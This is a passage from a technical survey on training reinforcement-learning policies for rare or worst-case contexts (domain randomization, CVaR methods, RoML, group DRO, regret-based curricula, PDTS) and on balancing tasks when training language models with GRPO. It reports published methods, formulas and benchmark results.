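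Koprulu and colleagues report very small p-values for RACGEN's advantage. Their statistical tests appear to pool returns from many contexts, even though all returns from one training run come from the same policy. The landing experiment had only five runs per method, so the p-values are probably too small.

Both distributions must also have the same general shape as the assumed target. In the door task, the auxiliary distribution ended up centred on doors to the right of the room's middle. Doors at the far left can be risky too, but a single-peaked distribution cannot concentrate on both sides.

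### Learned randomization distributions

Newer methods use neural networks to represent more complicated sampling distributions. GoFlow, which Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, uses a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes simple random numbers into a flexible distribution. The sampling distribution q and the policy together maximise:

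E[J(π, c)] + α · H(q) − β · KL(q_old ‖ q)

The entropy H(q) rewards a wide spread of contexts, and the KL divergence penalises abrupt changes in q. GoFlow therefore favours a broad range of contexts that the policy can handle, rather than rare ones. If the policy stays fixed until q settles, q(c) becomes proportional to e^(J(π, c)/α). For policy A from the first example, which returned 100 on dry floor, 60 on wet floor and −200 on ice, α = 100 would give shares of 58%, 39% and 3%, whereas uniform sampling would give ice a third of the episodes. Sampling fewer contexts where the policy fails avoids wasting time on impossible ones, but it can also reduce practice on a solvable context that the policy has not yet learned.

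Curtis and colleagues measured coverage, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn contexts in which the return passed a threshold. GoFlow matched or beat uniform sampling and three other learned distributions on all the simulated tasks. It did especially well when the solvable contexts formed an irregular region. Training was sometimes unstable, and raising β helped but slowed learning. Coverage is an average over contexts, so two policies with the same coverage can fail in different contexts.

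Three papers from 2026 try to make such changes more stable. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* varies 25 parameters of a simulated heated room. It scores candidate settings and fits a flow to the scored candidates, which avoids noisy gradient updates. *HORIZON* widens the ranges of physical parameters during training and returns to a saved checkpoint if an expansion fails. For walking robots, *LocoWM* takes 30% of its movement commands from newly added parts of the range and 70% from the part the robot has mastered.

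Training on a wider distribution can still make the policy worse. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that broader randomization lowered performance for several combinations of algorithm and task. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) instead narrows the distribution around the estimated parameters of one real system. That makes sense for a specialist robot, but the policy gets little practice in conditions far from the estimate.

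### A separate curriculum for each context

Extra episodes teach the policy little if it never succeeds in the context, because there is no success to reinforce. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make success more likely by starting some training episodes partway through the task, for example with the object already in the robot's grip. Each context has its own series of starting points, ordered by difficulty. The method moves the start back towards the real beginning when the policy succeeds often and closer to the goal when it fails often. If the success rate stalls between these levels, the method tries a harder start.

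A shared schedule can fail when contexts need different numbers of assisted episodes. Suppose each of two contexts gets four episodes. One needs one assisted episode and three from the real start, while the other needs three assisted episodes and one from the real start. Any schedule that gives both contexts the same number of assisted episodes fails at least one of them, but using a separate schedule for each solves both.

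*LUCID* (2026), a paper on robot hands, still uses a shared schedule. It tracks difficulty separately in each simulated environment but sets the adaptive randomization for all of them from the average. If 99% of environments reached the top level and 1% stayed at the bottom, all of them would train at 99% of the full randomization.

Aphale and Singh tested the idea on a robot arm that had to move objects to goals on a table or in the air. With a shared schedule, the robot learned only the table goals, but with separate schedules it learned both. In another experiment, it had to push objects and place them on a shelf. Success at shelf placement was 0% with a shared schedule and 61% with separate ones.

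Separate schedules help less when the policy learns all contexts at similar speeds. On six ordinary tasks, they gave higher average success during training than a shared schedule on four, equal success on one and lower success on one. Schedules shared within known groups worked even better in the shelf experiment, but failed when a group mixed easy and hard goals. The method needs a simulator that can restore intermediate states, so it is difficult to use on a physical robot.

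### Fixed data and missing conditions

A trainer with only recorded data can't draw new episodes from a rare context. With driving logs like those Guillen-Perez used, training can revisit rare moments more often, but the log doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier. Oversampling recorded data therefore has the same limits as loss weighting. *CAPS* (2025), which also prioritizes rare driving samples, suggests using the same scores to decide which new recordings to keep. This can add rare examples, but only as fast as cars encounter them.

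A simulator can produce only the conditions built into it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that randomization can help when the real system lies within or near the training range, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. If the simulator has no ice, then q(ice) = 0 and no importance weight can make up for the missing episodes. The crash-rate estimates by Feng and colleagues likewise cover different roads and traffic but not different weather. The conditions a simulator does include may also be unrealistic. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling other drivers' behaviour make simulated training and testing less useful.

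### When the weights become too large

Oversampling one rare context can increase the variance of the cost estimate if it takes episodes away from another. Suppose two contexts each have a probability of 0.001 and a cost of 1,000, so the true average cost is 2. The trainer knows about only one of them and draws it half the time, while the other's share falls to 0.00001. An episode from the overlooked context then has a weight of 100 and counts as a cost of 100,000. The variance is about 100,000, compared with 1,996 under natural sampling.

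The estimate can also look reliable when it is wrong. The overlooked context has a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 episodes. The estimated average cost is then about 1, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 0.01. If the context appears once, the estimate jumps to about 11. Removing the importance weights prevents this jump, but the policy then gets only a hundredth of the practice in the overlooked context that it would get under natural sampling.

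The safeguard from failure-rate testing, drawing half of all episodes from the natural distribution, also works here. It keeps every weight at or below 2 and lowers the variance to about 1,980, slightly less than under natural sampling. This prevents the damage but barely reduces the noise until the trainer finds the second context.

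## Training on the contexts where the policy does worst

A rare context needs no extra training if the policy already does well there. A trainer can instead measure the policy's return in each context and put more weight on the contexts with the worst results, which may not be the rarest. In the table below, policy A is from the first example, and C and D are other policies that training on the same floors might produce. The best achievable returns are still 100, 70 and 50.

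| Policy | Dry floor (90%) | Wet floor (9%) | Ice (1%) | Rarest floor | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | −200 | Ice | Ice | Ice |
| C | 100 | 20 | 45 | Ice | Wet | Wet |
| D | 60 | 65 | 45 | Ice | Ice | Dry |

For policy A, all three signals are highest on ice. Policy C has nearly mastered ice, but a rarity score would keep adding weight there while the policy loses 50 points on wet floor. Policy D has its lowest return on ice, but it can gain only 5 more points there, compared with 40 on dry floor. Low return can therefore mislead too, and regret corrects for this by measuring how much the policy can still gain.

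The drawback of using performance is that the trainer has to run the policy in each context often enough to know where it does badly, and those contexts can change as the policy learns.

### CVaR as reweighting with a cap

To train on CVaR over contexts, the program follows this gradient:

∇CVaR(θ) = (1/α) · Σ p(c) · ∇J(θ, c), summed over the worst share α of contexts

Training multiplies the usual weight p(c) of each context in the tail by 1/α, the same cap on the weights as in the first example. A context on the boundary gets only enough weight to bring the total to 1, and all others get none. At α = 10%, ice gets 10% of the weight in policy A's training, and the rest goes to wet floor, where A is only 10 points below the best possible. Ice would get half the weight at α = 2% and all of it at 1% or below. The cap keeps an extremely rare context from dominating training, but it also limits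 how much training can improve the policy in such contexts. At α = 10%, a context with a probability of one in 10,000 still gets only 0.1% of the weight.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned this objective into a simple algorithm for simulated robots. Each round has three steps:

1. The program draws N settings of the simulator's physical parameters and runs the policy once in each.
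2. It finds the return that separates the worst share ε of these episodes from the rest.
3. It updates the policy on those worst episodes only.

When ε was small, discarding good episodes from the start made learning unstable, so the first rounds use ε = 1, which keeps every episode.

The stated objective is CVaR over contexts, but with only one episode per setting, sorting the results can't separate bad contexts from bad luck, such as policy A's occasional falls on dry floor. This problem matters less in a simulator with little randomness within episodes.

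In the main test, a one-legged robot hopped forward with torso masses between about 3 and 9. Policies trained on a single mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The EPOpt policy, trained with ε = 10% on masses drawn from a normal distribution, did well at nearly every mass tested, with almost no loss in performance at any of them. The comparison favors EPOpt because the other policies had never trained on varied masses. A policy trained on the average over the same masses would be the right baseline for measuring how much performance is lost by using only the worst tenth.

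### CVaR over everything that can go wrong

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, deliberately apply CVaR to all the randomness in an episode. Their simulated car must turn left across traffic or merge onto a highway, while other drivers yield, ignore it or accelerate at random. A critic predicts both the mean and the variance of the future return. If the return is normally distributed, then:

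CVaR = mean − k · (standard deviation)

Here k depends only on α, falling from 2.42 at α = 2% to zero at α = 100%. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.79 and 0.29 instead, because it uses α itself in place of the α-quantile of the normal distribution. If the code has the same error, the policies are much less cautious at low α than they should be for the stated α. The network receives α as an input, so an operator can adjust the car's caution after training.

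On the merging task, all settings of α up to 0.6 succeeded in every test run under training conditions. Tang and colleagues then made the traffic faster or denser in six ways and ran 100 trials of each. The totals include DDPG, a standard algorithm that maximises average return:

| Policy | Collisions in 600 trials | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 1 | 24 |
| α = 0.3 | 2 | 297 |
| α = 0.6 | 9 | 501 |
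| α = 1.0 | 73 | 505 |
| DDPG | 22 | 578 |

The most cautious policy avoided collisions mostly by not merging. A collision lost 50 points, an unfinished merge earned nothing, and a successful one earned between 10 and 60 depending on speed. DDPG's average return was therefore at least 7.8, and the cautious policy's was at most 2.3. On the left turn, the policy with the same α completed every turn without a collision, even in faster and denser traffic, so caution only made the turn slower. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 points was no substitute, because the resulting policies often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

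A cautious policy gives up less return if the agent can rule out contexts as it acts. Xie and colleagues train several networks to estimate the context from recent experience, and treat the spread of the estimates as the range of remaining plausible contexts. Their method samples contexts from that range, predicts the return in each, and trains the policy on the fraction α with the lowest predicted returns. After a few movements, the robot in their peg example can therefore stop allowing for uncertainty about the strength of its actions, while staying careful about the peg's size.

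### Blindness to success

Training only on bad episodes can discard examples of the behaviour that would prevent them. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this blindness to success and demonstrate it in a maze. A short path to the goal passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points, while a longer path avoids the guard. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path is better on the worst 5% of episodes.

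A standard CVaR method never learned the long path. During training, the agent took that path in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%. Most of the worst ones reached neither the goal nor the guard and returned exactly −32. The update explains why learning then stopped:

gradient ∝ Σ (R − q) · ∇ log π(episode), summed over episodes with R ≤ q

R is an episode's return, and q is the return at the edge of the tail. If all the worst episodes return −32, then q is also −32, so every factor R − q is zero and the policy doesn't change.

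A larger batch does not help. Suppose a share β of the policy's episodes have the same lowest return, where β is greater than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that with N episodes per update, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most:

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 episodes per update, that chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

Their remedy, soft risk, starts with all episodes and narrows the selection gradually. At update m out of M, the program trains on the worst share:

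α′ = max[ α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M) ]

In the maze, with α = 5% and 250 updates, this share is 52.5% after 100 updates and falls to 5% after 200. EPOpt uses a cruder version of the same idea by setting ε = 1 in its first rounds.

Soft risk alone still failed, because early training on nearly all episodes taught the agent the short path. The full method, CeSoR, also changes the simulator's settings so that guards appear more often and impose larger penalties. Importance weights, kept between 1/5 and 5 to limit noise, correct for this change. The agent learned the long path only with both parts, because with harder conditions alone it did not learn from its successful episodes.

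The same combination helped in two other tasks. In a driving game, CeSoR improved return in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%, while the standard CVaR method did worse on that measure than ordinary average-case training. In a task where the agent rents servers to handle user requests, the standard CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand peaked, so it lost less average return.

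### Hard contexts instead of bad episodes

Selecting whole contexts avoids part of this problem. If ice is in the tail, training uses the good episodes on ice as well as the bad ones, so the policy can learn from its successes there.

Selecting the worst contexts instead of the worst episodes also removes a bias in the gradient. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline b, such as a critic's prediction, from the return to reduce noise. Over all episodes, this doesn't change the expected gradient, because the episodes' probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of that sum is zero. Over only the worst episodes, the baseline does change the expected gradient, because the policy affects their total probability. Only b = q, the return cutoff for the worst episodes, gives the right gradient, and a different baseline can even reverse its direction. When whole contexts are selected,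 the policy has no influence on their probabilities p(c), and the probabilities of the episodes within each context again add up to 1. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, prove that any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters then adds no bias.

The proof assumes that the tail contexts are known. In the experiments, the simplest version, which filters each batch, selected them from a single run per context, so luck again affected the selection. On a simulated running cheetah whose mass varied, this version's return on the worst 5% of contexts was only 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary training. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding 95% of each batch left it too small, and selection by luck may also have contributed.

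Their main method, RoML, trains on every episode and changes which contexts the simulator draws:

1. The program draws a batch of contexts from an adjustable distribution and runs the policy in them.
2. It updates the policy on the whole batch.
3. It shifts the distribution towards the contexts with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth of the batch.

In the robot tests, a fifth of each batch still came from the original distribution, so the program could detect when other contexts became the hardest. This updating mattered, since a simpler sampler that picked the five worst of the first 100 contexts and trained only on those did no better than ordinary training on one task and did worse on three.

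RoML ran on top of two existing methods, VariBAD and PEARL, whose agents infer their context from experience. The table gives average results over 30 training runs for six of the 18 comparisons, with the existing method's return first and RoML's second:

| Simulated robot and varying property | Existing method | Worst 5% of contexts | All contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1,072 → 1,259 | 1,558 → 1,581 |
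| Cheetah, ten properties | VariBAD | 1,126 → 1,227 | 1,893 → 1,819 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1,283 → 1,378 | 1,645 → 1,580 |
| Ant, mass, head size and damping | VariBAD | 1,365 → 1,368 | 1,476 → 1,472 |
| Cheetah, mass | PEARL | 1,115 → 1,186 | 1,726 → 1,553 |
| Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | PEARL | 800 → 808 | 1,655 → 1,437 |

Performance in the worst contexts improved in all 18 comparisons, and the overall average also rose in five. Some of the gains in the worst contexts are too small to matter, though, and in the last row, a gain of 8 points there does not justify a loss of 218 points on average.

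RoML needs a simulator with adjustable contexts and a known starting distribution. If the adjustable distribution has a single peak, RoML can concentrate on only one group of hard contexts. The curriculum method RACGEN has the same limitation.

### Minimax and the group DRO update

A minimax method has no cap on the weights. Group DRO, a widely used version from supervised learning, comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It keeps a weight w(c) for each group, which here means a context, and alternates between two updates:

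w(c) ← w(c) · e^(η · L(c)) / Σ w(k) · e^(η · L(k)), summed over all contexts k

θ ← θ − η′ · Σ w(c) · ∇L(c), summed over all contexts c

L is the loss, and η and η′ are step sizes. For a policy, L can be the negative of the return. Policy A's losses are then −100 on dry floor, −60 on wet floor and 200 on ice. Suppose the weights start at the training frequencies and η = 0.01. The first update multiplies the three weights by e^(−1), e^(−0.6) and e^2:

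| | Dry floor | Wet floor | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Multiplier | 0.37 | 0.55 | 7.39 |
| Product | 0.331 | 0.049 | 0.074 |
| New weight | 73% | 11% | 16% |

If the policy stayed the same, ice would have 79% of the weight after the second update and 99% after the third. In practice the policy improves on ice, which slows the shift. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the weights, but multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten.

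Implementations differ in how they measure the loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a version that picks a group uniformly at random and updates its weight from one example. The version in *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition, draws a mixed batch and uses each group's mean loss. If batches follow the natural frequencies, many will contain no ice episodes and the rest will often contain only one, so the weight on ice will depend heavily on chance. Even when the losses are measured accurately, large neural networks can overfit the small groups that receive extra weight.

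### The case against minimax

Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts*, object that minimax can give most of the weight to a context that almost never occurs, or to one where nothing will improve the result.

The robot example shows how the second problem arises in group DRO. Suppose the policy already earns the maximum possible on each of the three floors (100, 70 and 50). Ice still has the highest loss, so each update multiplies its weight relative to dry floor by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Eventually nearly all the training is on ice, where the policy cannot improve, and its performance on dry floor may decline. If L is the regret instead, all three losses are zero and the weights stop changing.

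Osama and colleagues use regret for this reason, following a proposal by the statistician Leonard Savage from 1951. To deal with improbable contexts, they also limit the adversary to probabilities that are consistent with the data. From n training examples, they compute the observed frequencies p̂ and allow any distribution p′ with:

KL(p̂ ‖ p′) ≤ (1/n) · [ K · log₂(n + 1) − log₂(1 − b) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, K is the number of contexts, and b is the confidence that the true distribution is in the set. If ice makes up 1% of the data and b is 99%, the adversary could raise its share to about 20% after 100 episodes, but only to about 2% after 10,000.

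With unlimited data, the method therefore becomes ordinary average-case training. This is sensible for someone who wants good average performance but doesn't know how often each context occurs. It doesn't help an operator who knows that ice is rare but still needs the robot to stay upright on it. That operator should keep using regret but remove the limit.

In a test with ten contexts, the program chose how much stock a shop should order, using 400 past observations. One context supplied 70% of them. The approximate excess costs, averaged over contexts or in the worst one, were:

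| Method | Worst context | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 105 | 23 |
| Minimax on raw cost | 80 | 25 |
| Regret with plausible frequencies | 60 | 28 |

Minimising regret gave the best worst-case result, with a small loss on the usual mix of contexts. The comparison favours this method because it measures excess cost, which is itself regret. The problem also has only one decision and no exploration. Estimating the best cost in each context is easy here, but it is the hard step in reinforcement learning.

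### Finding environments with high regret

Training on high regret requires an estimate of the best achievable return. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, gets one from a second agent. An adversary network builds an environment, such as a maze, and two agents each play several episodes in it. The protagonist is the policy that the trainer wants to improve, and the antagonist supplies the comparison:

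Estimated regret = (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return)

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase the difference between the antagonist's return and the protagonist's, and the protagonist learns to decrease it. If a maze's goal is unreachable, the antagonist and the protagonist get the same return, so the adversary gets no reward. The adversary gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

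The estimate can be too low or too high. If both agents get a return of −200 on ice, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 250. Chance alone can also make the estimate too high, because the formula compares a best return with an average. Suppose both agents succeed in half their runs and no policy could do better. With four runs by the antagonist, the expected estimate is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the true regret is zero. Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's best return because it made the adversary's reward less noisy in their experiments.

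PAIRED also did poorly in the RoML tests. On the cheetah with varying mass, its return was 438 in the worst 5% of contexts and 662 on average, both well below VariBAD's. PAIRED was run with settings from the original maze experiments, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Prioritized level replay needs neither a second agent nor an adversary. The program draws random environments, estimates the regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for repeated training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying stored environment i as:

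(1 − ρ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (n − nᵢ) / Σ (n − nⱼ)

S is the regret estimate, h turns it into a priority, and β sets how strongly training concentrates on the highest-priority environments. The second term favours environments whose estimates are old, where n is the current episode and nᵢ is the episode in which the program last updated the estimate for environment i. Without this term, an environment could keep an outdated score for a long time.

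Replay works well for rare contexts once the program has found them. A context with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 random draws, and after that the program can train on it as often as needed. But *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out that random search becomes inefficient when environments have many parameters, because a random draw is then very unlikely to produce a useful environment.

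### When the regret estimate fails

Without an antagonist, the program has to estimate regret from the policy's own experience. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. Positive value loss averages how much better things went than the critic predicted during an episode. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the best return so far in that environment with the critic's prediction. Both can miss a context where the policy has always failed. If the robot has never earned more than −200 on ice and the critic correctly predicts −200, both estimates are close to zero.

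Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing regret estimates fail to identify the more challenging environments. The problem is worst when a small share of parameter settings requires a much more complex policy, and it grows with environment size. Their new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, identified challenging environments more reliably and led to better policies.

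Another option is to stop estimating regret. For tasks that end in success or failure, the learnability of a context is:

Learnability = s · (1 − s)

An environment's learnability score is highest when the policy succeeds 50% of the time and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. *No Regrets* (2024) found that positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo correlate poorly with learnability, and that choosing environments by learnability often worked better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the learnability score for this reason.

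Learnability has the same form as the slope of the success rate in the earlier two-action problem, so it selects contexts where an update can change the success rate most. This is a different goal from improving worst-case return. If the robot succeeds in 99% of episodes on dry floor, 50% on wet floor and 1% on ice, learnability is 0.25 for wet floor and 0.0099 for both dry floor and ice. A context where the policy never succeeds scores zero, whether it is impossible or just unlearned. The method relies on progress in easier contexts to produce the first successes in hard ones. This can work when contexts call for similar behaviour, but it helps little with a hard context unlike the rest.

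### Predicting which contexts are hard

All these methods spend simulation time finding bad contexts. An earlier method, MPTS, reduces this time with a network that predicts the policy's return from the context's parameters, using results from recent training. The program can then score many candidate contexts and run the policy only in those that look hardest.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that this breaks down when the program chooses from too many candidates. Suppose a robot does steadily worse as friction falls, and the program picks the 64 hardest of 4,096 random friction values. If the predictions are accurate, all 64 will lie in roughly the lowest 1.6% of the range. The policy then trains on almost identical contexts and may get worse at everything else. On a simulated walking robot, MPTS collapsed in this way when it chose from eight times as many candidates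 as it ran.

Their method, Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS), chooses a batch that is both hard and varied by maximising:

Σ (predicted difficulty of context i) + γ · Σ ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖², summed over the chosen contexts and pairs of them

The second sum rewards distance between the contexts' parameters. The program also draws one random sample from the predictor's range of plausible difficulties, so it sometimes picks contexts with uncertain predictions. With these changes, it can consider 64 candidates for every one it runs.

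On two of the cheetah tasks from the RoML study, again with PEARL as the underlying method, the returns in the worst 5% of contexts were:

| Varying property | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

On each of three domain-randomization tasks, PDTS beat average-case training on the worst 10% of contexts by more than 8%, and on one of them, a simulated moon landing, by 73%. It also matched average-case training's best average return in fewer steps, by a factor of 2.4 on a task where a robot arm pushes an object and 1.3 on the moon landing. Each result comes from seven training runs.

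PDTS requires that the context's parameters be known and that difficulty change smoothly with them. In two tests with camera images, the correlation between predicted and actual returns was above 0.5, which is enough to rank contexts roughly. The study did not test a narrow band of bad settings surrounded by easy ones, which would be harder to predict, especially if training had seldom sampled it.

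### How much average return each method gives up

The comparisons below show the worst-case gain alongside the change in the average. They come from different tasks and use different reference policies, so the size of the loss matters more than the ranking.

| Method and task | Reference | Worst cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, hopping robot | Trained on one mass | Stable at nearly every mass tested | Almost no loss |
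| Worst Cases Policy Gradients, merging, α = 2% | DDPG | Collisions 3.7% → 0.2% | Successes 96% → 4% |
| Filtering to the worst 5% of contexts, cheetah, mass | VariBAD | −96% | −93% |
| RoML, humanoid, mass | VariBAD | +7% | −4% |
| RoML, cheetah, mass, head size and damping | PEARL | +1% | −13% |
| Minimax, stock control | Average-case | Excess cost 105 → 80 | Excess cost 23 → 25 |
| Regret with plausible frequencies, stock control | Average-case | Excess cost 105 → 60 | Excess cost 23 → 28 |
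| PAIRED, cheetah, mass | VariBAD | −59% | −58% |
| PDTS, moon landing | Average-case | +73% | About equal |

Group DRO did poorly on both measures in the domain-randomization tests by Qu and colleagues. Level replay and learnability are harder to judge on these measures because studies of them usually measure success in new environments instead of loss on the training mix.

The largest losses have two causes. The cautious merging policy did what its objective rewarded, since refusing to merge safely avoids the worst outcomes. The filtered cheetah training and PAIRED did worse on both measures, so their policies had learned badly. A higher α might help the merging policy, but the cheetah policies need a better training method. RoML and PDTS kept most of their average performance partly because they trained on every episode they ran and kept covering varied contexts.

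RoML's effect on average return ranged from a small gain to a 13% loss, so the loss depends on the task and the underlying method as well as the objective. A trainer can measure the tradeoff by dividing the loss in average return by the gain in the tail. For each point RoML gained in the worst 5% of contexts, average return fell by about 0.7 points for the humanoid and 27 points for the cheetah with PEARL.

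## Balancing tasks in reinforcement learning of language models

Developers often train one language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks at once. In this setting, the policy is the model, an episode is one answer to one prompt, and the context is the prompt's task or domain. The average-case objective, as in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), weights each domain's expected reward by its share of the prompts. When a program can check the answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is the success rate. Developers can choose the shares freely, but a domain's influence on the model can differ greatly from its share.

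### Prompts that produce no gradient

GRPO reinforces the answers to a prompt that beat their group's average. The advantage of answer i measures how far it did so:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all G answers in a group earn the same reward, whether right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. At a success rate of s, this happens with probability:

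s^G + (1 − s)^G

With eight answers per prompt, the probability that all succeed or all fail, making the prompt unusable, is 85% at a success rate of 2% and 0.8% at 50%. If two tasks with these success rates have the same number of prompts, the harder task provides less than a sixth as many usable ones. Sampling more answers helps, but at a success rate of 2%, 23% of prompts are still unusable with 72 answers.

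Unusable prompts can still affect training if the loss includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems.

Usable prompts also differ in how much they can influence training. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that a prompt's gradient has an upper limit proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. The limit is highest when half the answers are correct, and falls to 66% of that maximum when one in eight is correct. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) points out that length also matters if the loss is an average over all tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in a batch, because each prompt's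 weight is then its share of the tokens. A task with answers four times as long gets four times the weight per prompt.

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured each task's gradient while sampling all tasks equally often. The squared size of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In a second mix, the squared size of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, although the models ended up answering more than 95% of the arithmetic problems correctly. A task's success rate alone therefore didn't predict its influence, and neither did answer length or the size of the advantages.

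The larger gradients did not bring larger improvements. When Wu and colleagues sampled large-gradient tasks more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons.

### Weighting domains by frequency

In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of skewed domain frequencies. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 4,000 prompts covering mathematics, film-review classification, factual questions and science questions. In the skewed versions, one domain supplied 75% of the prompts and each of the others about 8%. Compared with balanced training, accuracy rose on the common domain and fell on the rare ones in all 15 comparisons, by at most 2.7 points. Average accuracy fell from 46.7% to between 45.8% and 46.4%.

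Their remedy multiplies the rewards in a domain with frequency p by:

log(1 + 1/p)

Domain weighting lowers the common domain's share of the total weight from 75% to about 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel the multiplication, so the method omits that step. On its own, domain weighting changed average accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points on three models.

The full method adds a second weight for prompts that the model rarely answers correctly, and it had the best average on five of six models. The largest gain was on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% to 40.9%. That model's accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6% when factual questions dominated training, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.9% to 55.2% when mathematics dominated.

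Zhou and colleagues conclude that the logarithm works better than its square or the plain inverse frequency. But at these frequencies, the square and the inverse both make a prompt from a rare domain count about nine times as much as one from the common domain. Despite this similarity, they averaged 25.5% and 30.1% respectively on a LLaMA model trained mostly on film reviews. The inverse weights are nearly twice as large overall, which may have had some effect, but much of the 4.6-point gap is probably chance. Most of the method's reported gains are smaller than this gap.

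### Multi-Task GRPO

Weights based on task frequency don't change when a common task falls behind. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the weights during training to raise accuracy on the worst-performing task.

Group DRO moves weight towards groups with high loss, but we can't tell from GRPO's loss which task is worst. Ramesh and colleagues note that this loss can be zero both when all answers are right and when all are wrong. In fact, until the first update on a new batch, the loss without its KL penalty is zero for every task, whatever the success rate, because the advantages in each group of answers to the same prompt add up to zero.

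They use each task's average reward J(k) instead. Each task has a logit ξ(k), and a softmax turns the logits into weights z(k) that add up to 1. The update is:

ξ(k) ← ξ(k) − β · z(k) · [ J(k) − Σ z(j) · J(j) ], where the sum covers all tasks j

A task whose reward is below the weighted average gains weight. In a test with three puzzle tasks, this strict version of the rule soon put almost all the weight on whichever task was worst at the time. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, received almost no weight after the early steps.

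To prevent this collapse, the final method replaces J(k) in the update with:

s(k) = I(k) + λ · J(k)

I(k) is the change in the task's GRPO objective after the latest policy update. This change shows whether the update made the better answers in each group more likely, but the objective's level can't be used to rank tasks. Suppose three tasks have equal weights and λ is 0.2. Two have a reward of 0.3, but one is improving by 0.05 per update and the other has stalled. The third has a reward of 0.8 and has also stalled. Their signals are 0.11, 0.06 and 0.16, which average 0.11. The stalled weak task therefore gains weight, the improving one keeps its weight, and the strong one loses some.

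These weights have the intended effect only if they match the mix of usable prompts, so the method builds each batch as follows:

1. The program draws a target number of usable prompts for each task according to the weights.
2. It generates answers to about three times as many prompts as the batch needs, with extra prompts from tasks that often produce no gradient.
3. It discards the prompts whose answers all scored the same.
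4. It generates more for any task that is still short, up to a fixed number of rounds.

If 75% of a task's prompts are unusable, the program multiplies the task's sampling weight by four. The multiplier can't exceed five.

### Results on three and nine tasks

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles and ARC, where the model infers a rule from three examples. DAPO, one of the methods compared, is a version of GRPO that discards unusable prompts but doesn't preserve the task ratios.

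| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Adaptive weights without the sampler | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% on the worst task without a lower average than DAPO.

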